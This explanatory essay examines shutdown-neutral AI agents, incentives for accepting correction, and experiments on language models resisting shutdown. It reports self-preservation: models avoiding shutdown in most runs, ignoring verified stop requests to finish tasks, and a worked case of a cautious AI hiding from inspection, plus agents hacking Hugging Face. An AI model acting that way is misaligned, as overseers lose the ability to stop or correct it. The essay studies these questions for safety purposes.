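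In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, a neutral agent that chooses evenly between them collects an average value of 3, while an ordinary agent collects 4. If the distant coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and the ordinary agent would collect 100. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing an agent only with the best it could do at its chosen length, and they acknowledge that this differs from the everyday meaning. Thornley replies that outside such simple games, a neutral agent will act like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. It would plan and work normally, much like people who can't change their chance of dying.

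This reply works for most tasks, but the drawback would remain wherever an agent needs to keep itself running. A delivery robot might refuse to spend ten minutes recharging if a flat battery counted as a shutdown. Its owners would have to recharge it themselves or define shutdown more narrowly. That seems a minor drawback if the alternative is an agent that resists shutdown, but a serious one if ordinary agents would have stopped when asked.

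Thorstad thinks they often would, because a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an agent expects to do 10 units of good by continuing, with a 1% chance of causing a disaster worth −500 instead. Continuing is worth 4.9 on average and shutting down is worth 0, so the agent prefers to continue. If a worried human asks it to stop and it raises the chance of disaster to 5%, continuing is worth −15.5, so it stops, even without a gap in its preferences. However, the agent has to regard the disaster as bad and trust the human's judgement. Agents that have learned the wrong goals may do neither, and Thornley designed his proposal as a failsafe for such agents.

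### Influence by incentives

A developer could promise an AI something it already wants in return for accepting correction or admitting a mistake, instead of changing what the AI prefers. How well this works depends on whether and how the AI breaks the axioms.

Caution about risk can make an AI more or less likely to cooperate with human control. Suppose an AI gets 5 units if it accepts correction, and a 60% chance of 10 units and otherwise nothing if it resists. An expected-utility maximizer resists, because resistance has an expected value of 6. Buchak's cautious agent, with r(p) = p², gives the 60% chance a weight of only 0.36, so it values resistance at 3.6 and accepts correction. In a second case, submitting to an inspection gives an 80% chance of 10 units and otherwise nothing, while hiding guarantees 7. The expected-utility maximizer submits, because inspection has an expected value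 of 8, but the cautious agent values it at 6.4 and hides. A developer who wants a cautious AI to cooperate should therefore make the consequences of cooperating as certain as possible.

If an AI had cyclic preferences, whether it accepted correction could depend on its other options. For example, it might prefer shutdown to continuing unchanged, correction to shutdown, and continuing unchanged to correction. It would then refuse correction if the alternative were to continue unchanged, but accept it if the alternative were shutdown. Its owner could exploit this, and so could anyone else who controlled its options.

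All of this assumes that the AI's preferences affect how it behaves. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven language models. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, or adopting one policy rather than another. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers for each type of outcome. On average, these functions predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and never less than 88.9%.

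The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese texts into English. They told each model that it was competing and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three other models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which.

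| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges chose the work from the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or an outcome low in the ranking | 51.2% |
| An appeal to work hard, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, or a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, or no stated cause | 40.5% |

Offering a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A plain appeal to work hard improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could do better and the judges could notice. Bigger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than having nothing at stake.

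Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't show that those outcomes motivate a model. This makes it less worrying that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued some nationalities' lives above others, because such a ranking may have little influence outside the questions used to find it. The ranking is also a less useful guide to what to offer the model.

The models in the experiment may not have believed the sponsor was real, and people might not write better essays for an imaginary sponsor either. The researchers didn't test the most advanced models, and writing quality is only one kind of behavior that preferences could affect. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences did match their donation advice and the requests they refused. The result for harmful causes also shows that consequences can affect a model's work. Developers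 may have trained the models to avoid helping such causes, which would explain why those consequences mattered and the preferred ones didn't.

### Accidents and wrong goals

The erratic errors that Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks look more like accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal, and the two problems need different safeguards.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a customer's files, and a company requires two other copies of it to agree. If each copy independently makes this mistake 1% of the time, all three will make it together about one time in a million. If they all have a goal that deletion serves, they will agree every time, so the extra checks won't help. Random mistakes can be handled with repeated attempts, backups, limits on irreversible actions and pauses before important steps. Dealing with a consistent wrong goal requires finding and changing whatever in the training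 produced it, monitoring by something that doesn't share it, and a way to shut the agent down without its cooperation.

Testing can also reveal random faults more reliably than wrong goals. If a random fault occurs in one run in a thousand, a developer who does enough runs will find it and can estimate how often it occurs. An agent with a wrong goal might behave perfectly in every test because misbehaving there wouldn't serve the goal.

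Experiments on shutdown requests show how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In work discussed by Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models partway through a set of mathematics problems that continuing would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. If a firm goal of survival had caused the resistance, clearer instructions would probably not have changed the models' behaviour so easily.

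In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of coding agents at work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models, varying the task, the wording and the point of interruption. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% of tests on sessions recorded with real developers.

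How often models failed to comply depended heavily on the setup. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9% of the time on the first set of tasks and 11.7% on the second. In the developer sessions, it ignored or refused a plain request to stop 18.2% of the time. Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, and it treated this as a reason to finish quickly.

Biyani and colleagues didn't measure how much of this was random. Some of it looks like habit, since Qwen accounted for most of the cases on the second set in which a model called the request suspicious. Checking the signature seems to help with such doubts. In a smaller test where models couldn't check it, Qwen's rate on those tasks was 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had a rate of 23%, compared with 0% when it could check. Training models to obey every request wouldn't solve the problem. When the researchers hid fake requests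 in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, and Qwen stopped for none.

Signatures don't remove the need for an external switch. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish the task first. That may be a minor preference rather than a drive to survive, but either would pose the same problem for an operator trying to stop a dangerous action.

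### Why a non-rational mind can still be dangerous

An agent that breaks the axioms can still do harm if it is competent in the situation where the harm occurs. Cyclic preferences about cities wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a bank's computers. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had to persist and coordinate, and neither requires complete preferences or a consistent attitude to risk.

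An agent can also cause great damage without any lasting harmful goal. If it controls a power grid, one bad command may be enough, even if it would have chosen correctly on the next attempt. Its inconsistency might make things worse, because its operators couldn't use one failure to predict the next.

Neutrality about shutdown doesn't make an agent harmless. If it wants to steal money, it will steal as much as it can in whatever time it has. It won't use resources to keep people from switching it off, so they can limit the damage, but only if they notice the theft in time. An absolute prohibition on theft would address the harm more directly, though an agent following Barrington's version would have to keep track of small risks that add up.

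### Training for consistency and keeping the gaps

A developer might want an AI to be both predictable and easy to correct, but these aims can conflict. If Andrews's training penalty filled the preferential gaps between long and short futures, it would remove the property that Thornley's proposal depends on.

The conflict remains even when the neutral agent can rank its plans. In the coin example, it doesn't care whether the chance of a noon shutdown is 50% or 10%, as long as the coin totals by noon and by evening stay the same. An expected-utility maximizer would be indifferent in this way only if it valued four coins by noon exactly as much as ten by evening. If the evening total were twelve, it would likewise have to value four coins by noon as much as twelve by evening. It would then value ten coins by evening as much as twelve, but the neutral agent prefers twelve. No utility function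 over futures fits the neutral agent's choices, so a strict test of coherence would count the intended behaviour as an error.

Developers may be able to avoid most of this conflict by choosing carefully what to penalize. A penalty for inconsistent forecasts affects only the agent's probabilities. Penalties for inconsistent preferences could be limited to choices between options that leave the agent running for the same time. The agent would still prefer twelve coins to ten if it ran until evening either way, and it would never pay for a series of trades among plans of equal length that left it with the plan it started with. Its operators couldn't predict whether it would choose to run for a short time or a long time when it had a free choice, but they could predict that it wouldn't pay to make either outcome more likely.

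The main uncertainty is whether the effects of training would stay within those limits. The Llama model's reluctance to influence shutdown extended to cases where the researchers hadn't intended it, and a habit of ranking everything could spread in a similar way. Researchers could check this by training a neutral model to be consistent about same-length futures, then repeating the 500 questions about paying to delay shutdown.
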